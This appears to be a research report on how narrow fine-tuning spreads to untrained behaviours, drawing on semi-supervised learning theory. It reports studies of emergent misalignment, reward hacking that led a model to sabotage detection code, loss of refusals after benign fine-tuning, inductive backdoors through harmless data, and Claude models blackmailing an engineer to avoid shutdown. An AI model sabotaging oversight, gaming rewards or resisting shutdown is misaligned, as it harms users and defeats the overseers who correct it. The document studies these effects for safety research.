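# Predicting how narrow fine-tuning spreads to untrained behaviors from the geometry of a model's representations

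## What narrow fine-tuning is and what it means for it to spread

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already been trained. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It is then fine-tuned on a far smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a subject such as medicine or a task such as answering questions. Fine-tuning is narrow if all the examples show one limited task or behavior. Its effects are often narrow too, but sometimes the model also starts to behave differently on inputs that look nothing like the examples. Researchers have called this spillover, broad generalization or off-target effects; this report calls it *spread*.

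In the best-known case, from February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues trained GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, to write code with security holes. The model then praised Nazis and suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom. The team named the effect emergent misalignment. Experts in a survey had failed to predict it. This raises the question of whether anyone could have done so given only the training examples and the starting model, meaning the model just before fine-tuning.

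### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training uses a number called the loss to measure how far off those probabilities are. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives the standard version, in which the loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. Fine-tuners commonly count the loss only on the example answers, not on the user's requests, so a low loss means the model is now likely to produce answers like those in the examples.

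A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient, then computes a new gradient on the next batch of examples.

A toy model with two weights, 2 and 1, multiplies each of its two input numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Its only training example pairs the input (1, 2) with the target 5, but the model outputs 2 + 2 = 4. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is (−2, −4). Subtracting one-twentieth of the gradient from the weights changes them to 2.1 and 1.2, which raises the output to 4.5. For two inputs outside the training data, the same update raises the output on (3, 0) from 6 to 6.3 and leaves the output on (2, −1) at 3.

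The two inputs differ in their direction relative to the training input. Cosine similarity measures this by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The training input has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with (3, 0) and 0 with (2, −1), so a training step on this example cannot change the output on (2, −1). Comparing the inputs is enough here only because the gradient of this simple model's output is the input itself. In a real network, the gradients also depend on the weights and have to be computed.

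A real network also turns each token into a long vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own contribution to the vector it receives (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). If a two-number vector enters a layer as (1, 2) and the layer adds (0.5, −1), then (1.5, 1) comes out. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 480 activations in this model. As a rule of thumb, similar activations correspond to tokens that are similar in their context, with grammar dominating the earlier layers and meaning the later ones (CS221M course slides). We can therefore ask which prompts lie close together inside a model, which form clusters, and which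 differ along a common direction. These facts about activations, and the matching facts about gradients, make up the model's representation geometry.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Most of the experiments on spread instead use low-rank adapters, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + γ*BA*, where γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in *B*. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120, an adapter of rank 32 has about 328,000 trainable numbers in place of 26 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects studies with less favorable results. In one of them, adapters scored about two points lower than full fine-tuning on average across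 more than 100 tasks.

Spread does not seem to be specific to full fine-tuning or to adapters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment fell after insecure-code training both in two GPT models trained with full fine-tuning and in two Qwen models trained with rank-32 adapters. No model was trained both ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether one method causes more spread than the other.

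### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's group came across these results while studying whether models can describe their own habits, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). A model that had just been fine-tuned on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, and that low score prompted the group to ask it about other things.

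The training set had 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the answer contains a security flaw. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, stresses in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the user seems to be a novice and that the answer does not disclose the flaw. Nothing in the data mentions violence, politics or AI. According to Mew's *AIs behaving badly*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, which is roughly what one would expect. Its answers to ordinary questions were more surprising. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

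To measure how often this happened, the group had a second model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. As Nadaf restates the rule, an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count. About 20% of sampled answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, compared with about 6% on 48 questions that the group had registered in advance. The group chose the eight questions after the fact because they brought out interesting behavior, so 6% is the better guide to how often a broad set of questions would produce misaligned answers. Unmodified GPT-4o never gave such answers to the open-ended questions, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

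The effect depended on the amount and variety of data, and 500 unique examples had little effect. It also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question asked for code. *Nature* published an expanded version of the study in 2026. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute called its methodology sound in comments gathered for the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*.

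The most informative part of the experiment is a control that kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course. Models trained on this "educational" set did not become broadly misaligned, though they still learned the task. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), such models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. The Decoder quotes Evans as concluding that "intention matters, not just the code."

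Later work complicates that lesson. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a remark about preparing materials for a class to each question, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same remark. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. So in at least one model, the educational framing had confined the spread to prompts that resembled the training requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found that the educational framing did not reduce misalignment. The rates were, if anything, higher after training on the educational set (4.5 to 8.0%) than on the insecure one (1.8 to 5.2%). These rates are low and come from a single small model with a coarse grader, so I wouldn't call them a refutation.

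### What the examples leave open

The 6,000 examples train a model to write flawed Python on request, but they don't determine how it will answer questions about marriage. A model that writes insecure code when asked for code and is otherwise unchanged would fit the examples, and so would a model that is malicious everywhere. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general point that "infinitely many functions can match that data while diverging elsewhere."

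The toy model can also fit its training data in many ways. Fitting its single example requires only that the first weight plus twice the second equal 5, which is true of (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). On the untrained input (3, 0), these pairs give 15, 9 and 3. Gradient descent from the original weights, 2 and 1, ends at 2.2 and 1.4, which give 6.6. Starting from weights of zero, it ends at (1, 2), which gives 3. Both runs use the same training method and fit the same example perfectly, so their different answers on (3, 0) come entirely from the starting weights.

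Some evidence suggests that real models pass through both kinds of solution. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on the insecure code in runs of only about 40 steps, saving copies along the way. In the seven runs that ended in spread, the last copy without a statistically significant sign of it had already acquired 93% of the insecure-code skill on average, and all of it in two runs. Significance tests can miss small changes, so these copies may already have shown some spread. Still, performance on the trained task was a poor guide to behavior on other tasks.

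In the same study, fine-tuning spread in both of two runs with different random seeds for only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In three others, it spread in only one run. Some of that difference may be measurement noise. But if chance during training can decide whether fine-tuning spreads, a prediction from the starting model and the data can at best give a probability for such cases.

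### Three things to predict

A predictor may be used to tell whether a fine-tune will spread at all. Testing this requires some fine-tunes that spread and some that do not, such as models trained on insecure and secure code, or models of different sizes trained on the same dataset. Testing a method only on cases of emergent misalignment cannot show whether it would wrongly flag a harmless dataset.

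Predicting which prompts the change will affect is a separate problem from predicting what the change will be. GPT-4o mini misbehaved only when asked for code, and the educational GPT-4.1 models mostly when a question mentioned a class. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far apart the starting model's activations were on the training prompts and a set of evaluation prompts, then compared those distances with how harmful the answers were after training. Such distances can rank questions from most to least exposed, but they can't show whether the answers will become cruel, dishonest or merely terse.

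A prediction also has to cover which kinds of misaligned behavior will appear. The insecure-code model was misaligned in some ways but not others. It refused to give a napalm recipe, and it turned down harmful requests far more often than a jailbroken model, which had been fine-tuned to comply with them. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13 on their general benchmark. Someone who correctly predicted spread but expected the model to help with crimes on request would have prepared the wrong safeguard.

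Explanations offered afterwards tend not to separate these questions. "Intention matters" explains the educational control in GPT-4o, but it doesn't predict a rate or give any reason to expect the contrast to disappear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. AISI argues more broadly that most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are "post-hoc stories", and that the field needs quantitative theories that could have predicted those failures in advance.

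### Examples as labels

One candidate for such a theory borrows from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few examples that come with the right answer, or label, and many that don't. The model uses the unlabeled examples to learn how the data are arranged, then extends the labels along that arrangement. IBM's *What is semi-supervised learning?* describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning on a few labels as an approach of this type, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares pretraining with semi-supervised learning as ways of using unlabeled text. Both focus on performance at the intended task. The candidate theory applies the same rule to side effects. It treats each fine-tuning example as a label on one prompt, which spreads to other prompts along the structure learned in pretraining.

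The educational control keeps the same code in the answers but changes the requests, so on this view its labels may sit in a different neighborhood of prompts. The 7.1% of misaligned answers to class-like questions fits this view well. The reversed ordering in Qwen2.5-14B fits only if that model arranges the two sets of requests differently from GPT-4o. Because Qwen2.5-14B is an open model, one can measure its arrangement before fine-tuning.

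## Cases in which training on one task changed behavior on others

Fine-tuning on insecure code can change a model's behavior far outside coding, and so can fine-tuning on bad advice, outdated bird names or poems. Some of the changes caused by these other datasets are welcome. A theory of how fine-tuning spreads has to explain all of these cases, as well as which behaviors each dataset did not change.

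### Bad advice

Fine-tuning on insecure code had little effect on small models and often left the models it did affect incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with three sets of harmful advice: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% of answers were coherent, compared with 67% for earlier models trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and training a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, was enough to produce it.

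The advice in such datasets can be fairly ordinary, like what a careless human adviser might say. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 6,000 financial questions whose answers recommend, for example, putting an emergency fund into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate.

The subject of the advice seems to matter little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. All eight sets caused a similar degree of misalignment, and all caused more than insecure code did. The researchers attributed that gap to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code. Subtle errors, which came with more technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than blatant ones, such as telling someone never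 to see a doctor.

Narrow training can change answers to some questions much more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned. (The grader used a scale from 0 to 9, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for insecure code.) After training on the career advice, the rate of misaligned answers varied widely across the 44 test questions. It was generally highest for questions about safety and harm, and lower for those about worldview and everyday relationships.

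The paper's explanation is that questions about safety and harm lie closer to the training data. This may be right, but career advice is often about bosses and colleagues, and most people would probably place it nearer to everyday relationships than to physical harm. If closeness is the explanation, it has to be closeness in the model's representations, and researchers have to measure it before looking at the answers.

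Adding ordinary data may also limit the damage. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on each of the three kinds of advice from Turner's group, mixed half-and-half with ordinary chat. Of the six models, only the Qwen model trained on the financial advice showed significant misalignment, at 18% (give or take 8 points) on ten questions. The paper credits the chat data with suppressing the effect in the others. The starting model also seems to matter, since the same financial mixture had a negligible effect on Gemma.

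### Cheating at programming tasks

In all of these experiments, someone wrote bad answers and trained a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task without example answers, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

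In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about possible cheats, through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors and to reason about harmful goals. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, although the scoring program had never rewarded sabotage.

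The team then tried to repair the model with standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Cheating at programming had affected behavior in both settings, but the safety training corrected it only in chat. A theory that places good and bad behavior at opposite ends of a single scale would not predict this.

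### Refusals that disappear

Before emergent misalignment was named, researchers had seen fine-tuning cause a different kind of damage. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two models that normally refuse dangerous requests. They wrote 330 harmful test requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

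A single pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, had slightly smaller effects. These datasets cover many kinds of task, so this is not narrow fine-tuning in the strict sense, but it shows that training data can weaken a model's refusals without containing anything harmful.

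A much narrower training set of only ten conversations had a larger effect. In these conversations, the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out harmless requests. After training, the harmfulness rate rose from zero to as high as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2. The result shows that obedience can spread from harmless to harmful topics within one format. However, the test prompts also addressed the model by its new identity, so how the same models would respond without it remains untested here.

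In both models, fine-tuning on every benign dataset damaged safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training or the pretraining text may have covered the categories unequally. Because the pattern held across datasets, it probably comes from the starting models and not from the fine-tuning examples. If so, one could look for it before fine-tuning.

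Later work found that the choice of benign examples also matters. Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, searched benign datasets for examples whose activations or gradients resembled those of harmful ones. A model trained on 100 of these examples complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on a random selection.

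Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, deliberately removed a model's refusals on one subject at a time. They collected between 600 and 700 requests that the model refused, along with its refusals, and trained it to make those refusals less likely, without ever showing it a harmful answer. For each refusal, let *r* be its probability in the model under training divided by its probability in the starting model. With the method's one adjustable constant set to 1, the loss is 2 ln(1 + *r*). It starts at 1.39, when *r* is 1, falls to 0.19 when the refusal has become ten times less likely, and then approaches zero. The training pressure is therefore strong at first and weakens once a refusal has become rare.

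The researchers then measured how often the model refused requests in seven areas. In Mistral-7B, training on cybersecurity requests cut refusals in that area from 67% to 6%. Refusals in the "safety" area also fell, from 94% to 64%, while refusal rates for toxicity, bias and privacy changed by no more than two points. In Qwen-7B, the same procedure cut cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 10%, but safety refusals fell only from 98% to 91%. The paper describes the two models as behaving similarly, which seems too strong given that safety refusals fell 30 points in Mistral-7B and seven in Qwen-7B.

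Training on safety requests had much larger side effects. In Mistral-7B, it cut safety refusals from 94% to 37%, cybersecurity refusals from 67% to 10%, and bias refusals from 96.5% to 39.5%. Each fell by about 57 points, although the training targeted only safety. Refusals of toxic requests fell only from 100% to 96.5%.

In Mistral-7B, training on safety almost eliminated cybersecurity refusals, while training on cybersecurity left about two-thirds of safety refusals in place. The distance between the two groups of prompts is the same in both directions, so an account based on distance would need another factor, such as how widely each group is scattered, to explain the difference. The safety requests came from four benchmarks and were probably more varied than the cybersecurity requests.

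Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the starting model's activations. For each of the two subjects they trained on, they extracted the main direction along which activations for its prompts varied at layer 5, then compared that direction with the activations of prompts on other subjects. In Mistral-7B, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other subject. These overlaps match most of the damage, but they do not explain why the model kept refusing toxic requests so reliably, since toxicity also overlapped with safety. The model may have been so certain to refuse those requests before training that a real weakening barely changed the refusal rate.

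Losing refusals is different from becoming malicious, although the team calls both emergent misalignment. The insecure-code model gave malicious answers but still refused many harmful requests. A model that has lost its refusals may instead explain how to write malware in a friendly tone.

Adding examples of refusals from the other areas to the training data restored some of the lost refusals. In Mistral-7B, the refusal rate for cybersecurity recovered to 69.5%, slightly above its original level. The rate for bias recovered only to 56.5%.

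### Changes that begin with harmless data

Jan Betley's group followed up the insecure-code work with *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it might mention the electrical telegraph when asked about recent inventions.

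These examples are neither harmful nor false, so explanations that depend on bad intentions do not apply. A question about inventions has little in common with a question about birds, but the period connects them. Old bird names appear mostly in old books, and a model trained on those books can make the names more likely by making everything about the period more likely. In the terms of semi-supervised learning, the label seems to spread between prompts on different subjects, along a direction that corresponds to the writer's era.

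The same paper also describes a dataset of 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none identified him uniquely. A model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who read the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from innocuous data such as lists of numbers, would be even harder to detect by reading the data.

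Training on harmless data can also bring out useful abilities. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer requests. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, it may continue with a request for a cake recipe. Developers normally correct this by training on a wide range of requests and answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on a single task instead.

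The five training tasks were short Python programs, school mathematics problems, poems, recipes and chess games, with between 374 and 1,000 examples each. A judge model compared each trained model's answers to general requests with those of a model that had received ordinary instruction training. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time before any of this training. It won 23.7% of the time after training on mathematics alone, 22.9% on poems alone, 16.9% on Python alone and 14.6% on recipes alone. The results were similar in OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put any instruction data into its pretraining.

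These models learned to answer almost any request, mostly without carrying over the verse or Python of their training examples. When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model wrote a reasonable paragraph of prose and not a poem. The case is unusual because the specific behavior in the examples was not what spread.

The trained behavior stayed local in four of the five cases, but the chess model responded to nearly every request with a chess game. As a result, it won 2.1% of the time, no better than the untouched model. The researchers speculate that the behavior spread partly because chess games open with one of very few moves, which makes the start of an answer highly predictable.

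Features of the same training data can also differ in how widely they spread. The mathematics examples use a particular notation and end with four hash marks followed by the answer. Hewitt and colleagues used a separate model to measure how similar each test request was to the mathematics problems. The notation appeared only in answers to requests that closely resembled the problems, while the hash marks appeared at the end of answers to most requests. To predict both results from a single distance between the training prompts and a test prompt, a predictor would need a different threshold for each feature.

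So little training was enough evidently because the starting model was already close to following instructions, and many different kinds of training could make it do so. The group found that the untouched Llama-2-7B rated the right answer to a request above the answer to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary instruction training. They also wrote three rules by hand that adjusted the probabilities of the untouched model's next word. The rules made it more likely to stop as an answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the odds of 15 words. With these rules and no training, the model won 24.4% of the time, about as often as the best single-task model.

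### Safety training that has to spread

Safety training has to influence behavior in situations its examples do not cover, because no developer can write an example for every situation in which a model might do harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's safety training failed to do this in 2025, when Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety data was ordinary chats, but the scenario gave the model tools and let it act on its own. The researchers concluded that in situations the safety training did not cover well enough, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about AIs that behave badly.

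Researchers first tried to reduce misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on scenarios similar to the tests. In these scenarios, Claude had a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Training on these transcripts lowered the model's average rate of misaligned behavior in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers in which the model discussed its ethical reasons for behaving well. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

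Training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The researchers warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

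A dataset less similar to the tests worked better. In it, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so Claude itself has no tools and nothing to gain. About 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the three tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases did. The model trained on it also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in an audit, ahead of the models trained on either amount of test-like data.

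The quality of the answers accounted for most of this improvement. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate after training was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. The dilemmas came from the same process in both versions, so the distance between the training prompts and the tests can hardly explain the difference. To be useful, a method for predicting spread from geometry has to take the answers into account.

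Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents with no example conversations with users. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to be about blackmail. The change was incomplete, in that the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

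Lindsey (2026), at the same company, is less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found a few that carried over well and several that did not. Their best results came after repeated attempts, and they say they do not fully understand those results. If researchers could predict which datasets would carry over well, they would not need to train a model on each.

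Results can also depend on the starting model. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved a model's scores on several other tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used their own data to reproduce the main results in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect their synthetic data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

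### Where the changes stopped

Training on nearly every dataset changed some untrained behaviors and left others unchanged, and it was often hard to tell from the subject of the data which would change. The table lists the changed behaviors in the second column and the unchanged ones in the third. A wrong prediction about either kind counts equally against a theory.

| Training signal | What changed | What stayed unchanged, or nearly so | Was the spread wanted? |
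|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong career advice, OLMo 3 7B | Over 40% of answers to a broad set of questions became misaligned | Rates were lower for questions on worldview and relationships than on safety and harm | No |
| Harmful advice mixed half-and-half with chat | 18% of answers were misaligned in Qwen3-8B after financial advice | The other five models showed negligible misalignment | No |
| Cheating on programming tasks | Sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors | The tasks themselves never rewarded sabotage; later safety training repaired chat but not agentic behavior | No |
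| Everyday instructions (Alpaca), GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% | Some categories of harmful request were consistently less affected | No |
| Fewer cybersecurity refusals, Mistral-7B | Safety refusals fell from 94% to 64% | Toxicity, bias and privacy refusals moved by two points at most | No |
| Fewer safety refusals, Mistral-7B | Cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10%, bias refusals from 96.5% to 39.5% | Toxicity refusals fell only from 100% to 96.5% | No |
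| Outdated bird names | The model behaved as if in the 19th century | The model did not need to learn anything harmful or false | No |
| Poems, Llama-2-7B | Win rate on general requests rose from 2.4% to 22.9% | Answers to most other requests stayed in prose | Not intended, but useful |
| Chess games, Llama-2-7B | Nearly every answer became a chess game | Win rate on general requests stayed near 2% | No |
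| Good behavior in test-like dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behavior on the tests fell from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% with ethical reasons | Results in separate audits did not improve | Yes, but it stopped short |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behavior on the tests fell to about 1%, and audit results improved | Without the rewritten answers, the rate stayed at 19% | Yes |
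| Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | A gap remained between the model's own stated beliefs and those it attributed to Claude | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on good traits | Other alignment tests improved in GPT-OSS-20B | Other models improved much less | Yes |

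## The assumptions that let a few labels stand for many cases

Training on old bird names changed a model's answers about inventions, while the notation learned from training on mathematics problems appeared only on similar questions. If we treat each fine-tuning example as a label on one prompt, we need a rule for when that label also applies to other prompts. Researchers in semi-supervised learning have studied this problem for decades in simpler settings, such as sorting documents by topic. They have proved theorems about when a few labels are enough and when unlabeled examples help little or not at all.

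### What unlabeled data can add

Mey and Loog (2020) describe the standard setting in their survey *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. A learner receives *n* labeled inputs and *m* unlabeled ones, all drawn independently from one distribution, and has to find a rule that rarely mislabels a new input. The distribution combines P(X), how often each input occurs, with P(Y|X), how likely each label is for a given input. Predicting a label requires P(Y|X), but unlabeled examples are evidence only about P(X), so they can improve the prediction for a given input only if P(X) carries information about P(Y|X).

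A detailed map of where a country's people live won't help anyone guess who is left-handed, but it may well help them guess who speaks which dialect, because people in the same town tend to talk alike. Seeger made the point formally in 2000, as Mey and Loog recount. If the parameters that fix P(X) are independent of those that fix P(Y|X), no amount of unlabeled data changes what a learner should believe about the latter.

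In fine-tuning, the labels are behaviors and the unlabeled data is pretraining text. The resulting arrangement of prompts helps predict spread only if the model's responses to nearby prompts tend to change together.

### Four assumptions and a picture

In one example, a scatter of points forms two interlocking crescents. The upper one arches from (−1, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the lower one dips from (0, 0.5) through (1, −0.5) to (2, 0.5). Only two points are labeled, the left tip of the arch as red and the lowest point of the lower crescent as blue. The right tip of the arch, at (1, 0), is 2 units from the red point and half a unit from the blue one. A rule that copies the nearest label would color it blue, but most people who saw the whole scatter would color it red, along with the rest of the arch.

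Four assumptions would justify their choice, and they overlap a good deal.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the *smoothness assumption* this way: if two points in a high-density region are close, their outputs should be close too. The density condition matters here because the right tip and the blue point are close but separated by empty space.

Under the *cluster assumption*, two points share a label if some path joins them without leaving regions where data are dense. Rigollet (2007) made this precise in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*. Clusters are roughly the connected pieces of the region where the density of inputs is at least some threshold. Within each cluster, the probability that an input has label 1 must be either at least 1/2 everywhere or below 1/2 everywhere, so individual labels may be noisy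 as long as the more likely label stays the same.

*Low-density separation* applies the same idea to the boundary, so P(X) should be small where η(x) equals 1/2. In the picture, the boundary between red and blue then has to wind through the gap between the crescents.

The *manifold assumption* has two meanings, and Mey and Loog attribute some confusion to this. In the first, which is nearly the cluster assumption, points that are close along the surface on which the data lie have similar label probabilities. In the second, the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, which implies nothing about their labels. The crescents are curves in a plane, so they satisfy the second version however their points are labeled. Lafferty and Wasserman showed for regression, where outputs are numbers, that knowing the surface does not by itself let a learner improve faster, since a good method can adapt to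 the surface from labeled data alone. Finding that a model's activations lie near a low-dimensional surface is therefore not yet evidence that behaviors spread along it.

The survey also covers how Azizyan and colleagues turned the first version into a distance. A short step of length *dt* through a region of density *p* has a weighted length of e^(−α*p*) *dt*, and the distance between two points is the smallest total weighted length of any path between them. With α = 0 this is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose α is large enough that each unit of length along a crescent counts as only 0.1. The right tip of the arch is about 3.14 units from the red point along the curve, which gives a distance of 0.31. The gap between the tip and the blue point is empty, so its length of 0.5 counts in full, and the tip is now closer to red. A learner can choose α by testing on held-out labels, so it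 can fall back on ordinary distance if density turns out to be unhelpful.

When the cluster assumption holds, excess error, the expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum, can shrink exponentially with the number of labels *n*. Rigollet showed this for a rule that gives each known cluster the majority label among its labeled points. For cluster *j*, let δ_j be the cluster's probability times the average of |2η(x) − 1| inside it, where η(x) is the probability that x has label 1. That average is 1 if every point's label is certain and 0 if both labels are equally likely at every point. The excess error is then at most the sum over clusters of 2δ_j e^(−*n*δ_j²/2). With two equally likely clusters and certain labels, each δ_j is 0.5 and the bound is 2e^(−*n*/8), which is 0.16 for 20 labels and 0.013 for 40. Without such assumptions, excess error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so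 halving it takes four times as many labels.

If the labels in each cluster split 55 to 45, δ falls to 0.05 and the exponent shrinks a hundredfold. Rigollet proved that unlabeled data do not improve the rate of learning outside the clusters, and a prompt unlike anything in the pretraining text could easily fall there.

### Where unlabeled data fail

Ben-David, Lu and Pál concluded in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008) that without very strong assumptions about the labels, unlabeled data cannot improve the guarantees on how many labels a learner needs. They conjectured that it reduces the number needed by at most a constant factor, which depends on the set of rules the learner considers. Later work confirmed a version of this conjecture for many sets of rules and found exceptions for very rich ones.

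A constant factor can still be large. Mey and Loog give the example of two classes on concentric spheres. A learner that has identified the spheres from unlabeled data needs one label per sphere, while a learner without unlabeled data needs more labels as the dimension rises.

Golovnev and colleagues proved that when any assignment of labels to a finite set of inputs is possible, unlabeled data do not reduce the number of labels needed, at least compared with an ordinary learner allowed twice the error. This is because a label on one input rules out nothing about the labels on the others. Similarly, the insecure-code examples rule out nothing about how a model will answer questions about marriage, unless we add an assumption about which functions the model can learn or tends to learn.

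Between these extremes, Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, found large classes of problems where unlabeled data do help. Much depends on the gap between clusters. Unlabeled data help when the gap is too narrow for labeled points alone to reveal the clusters but wide enough for the unlabeled points to reveal them.

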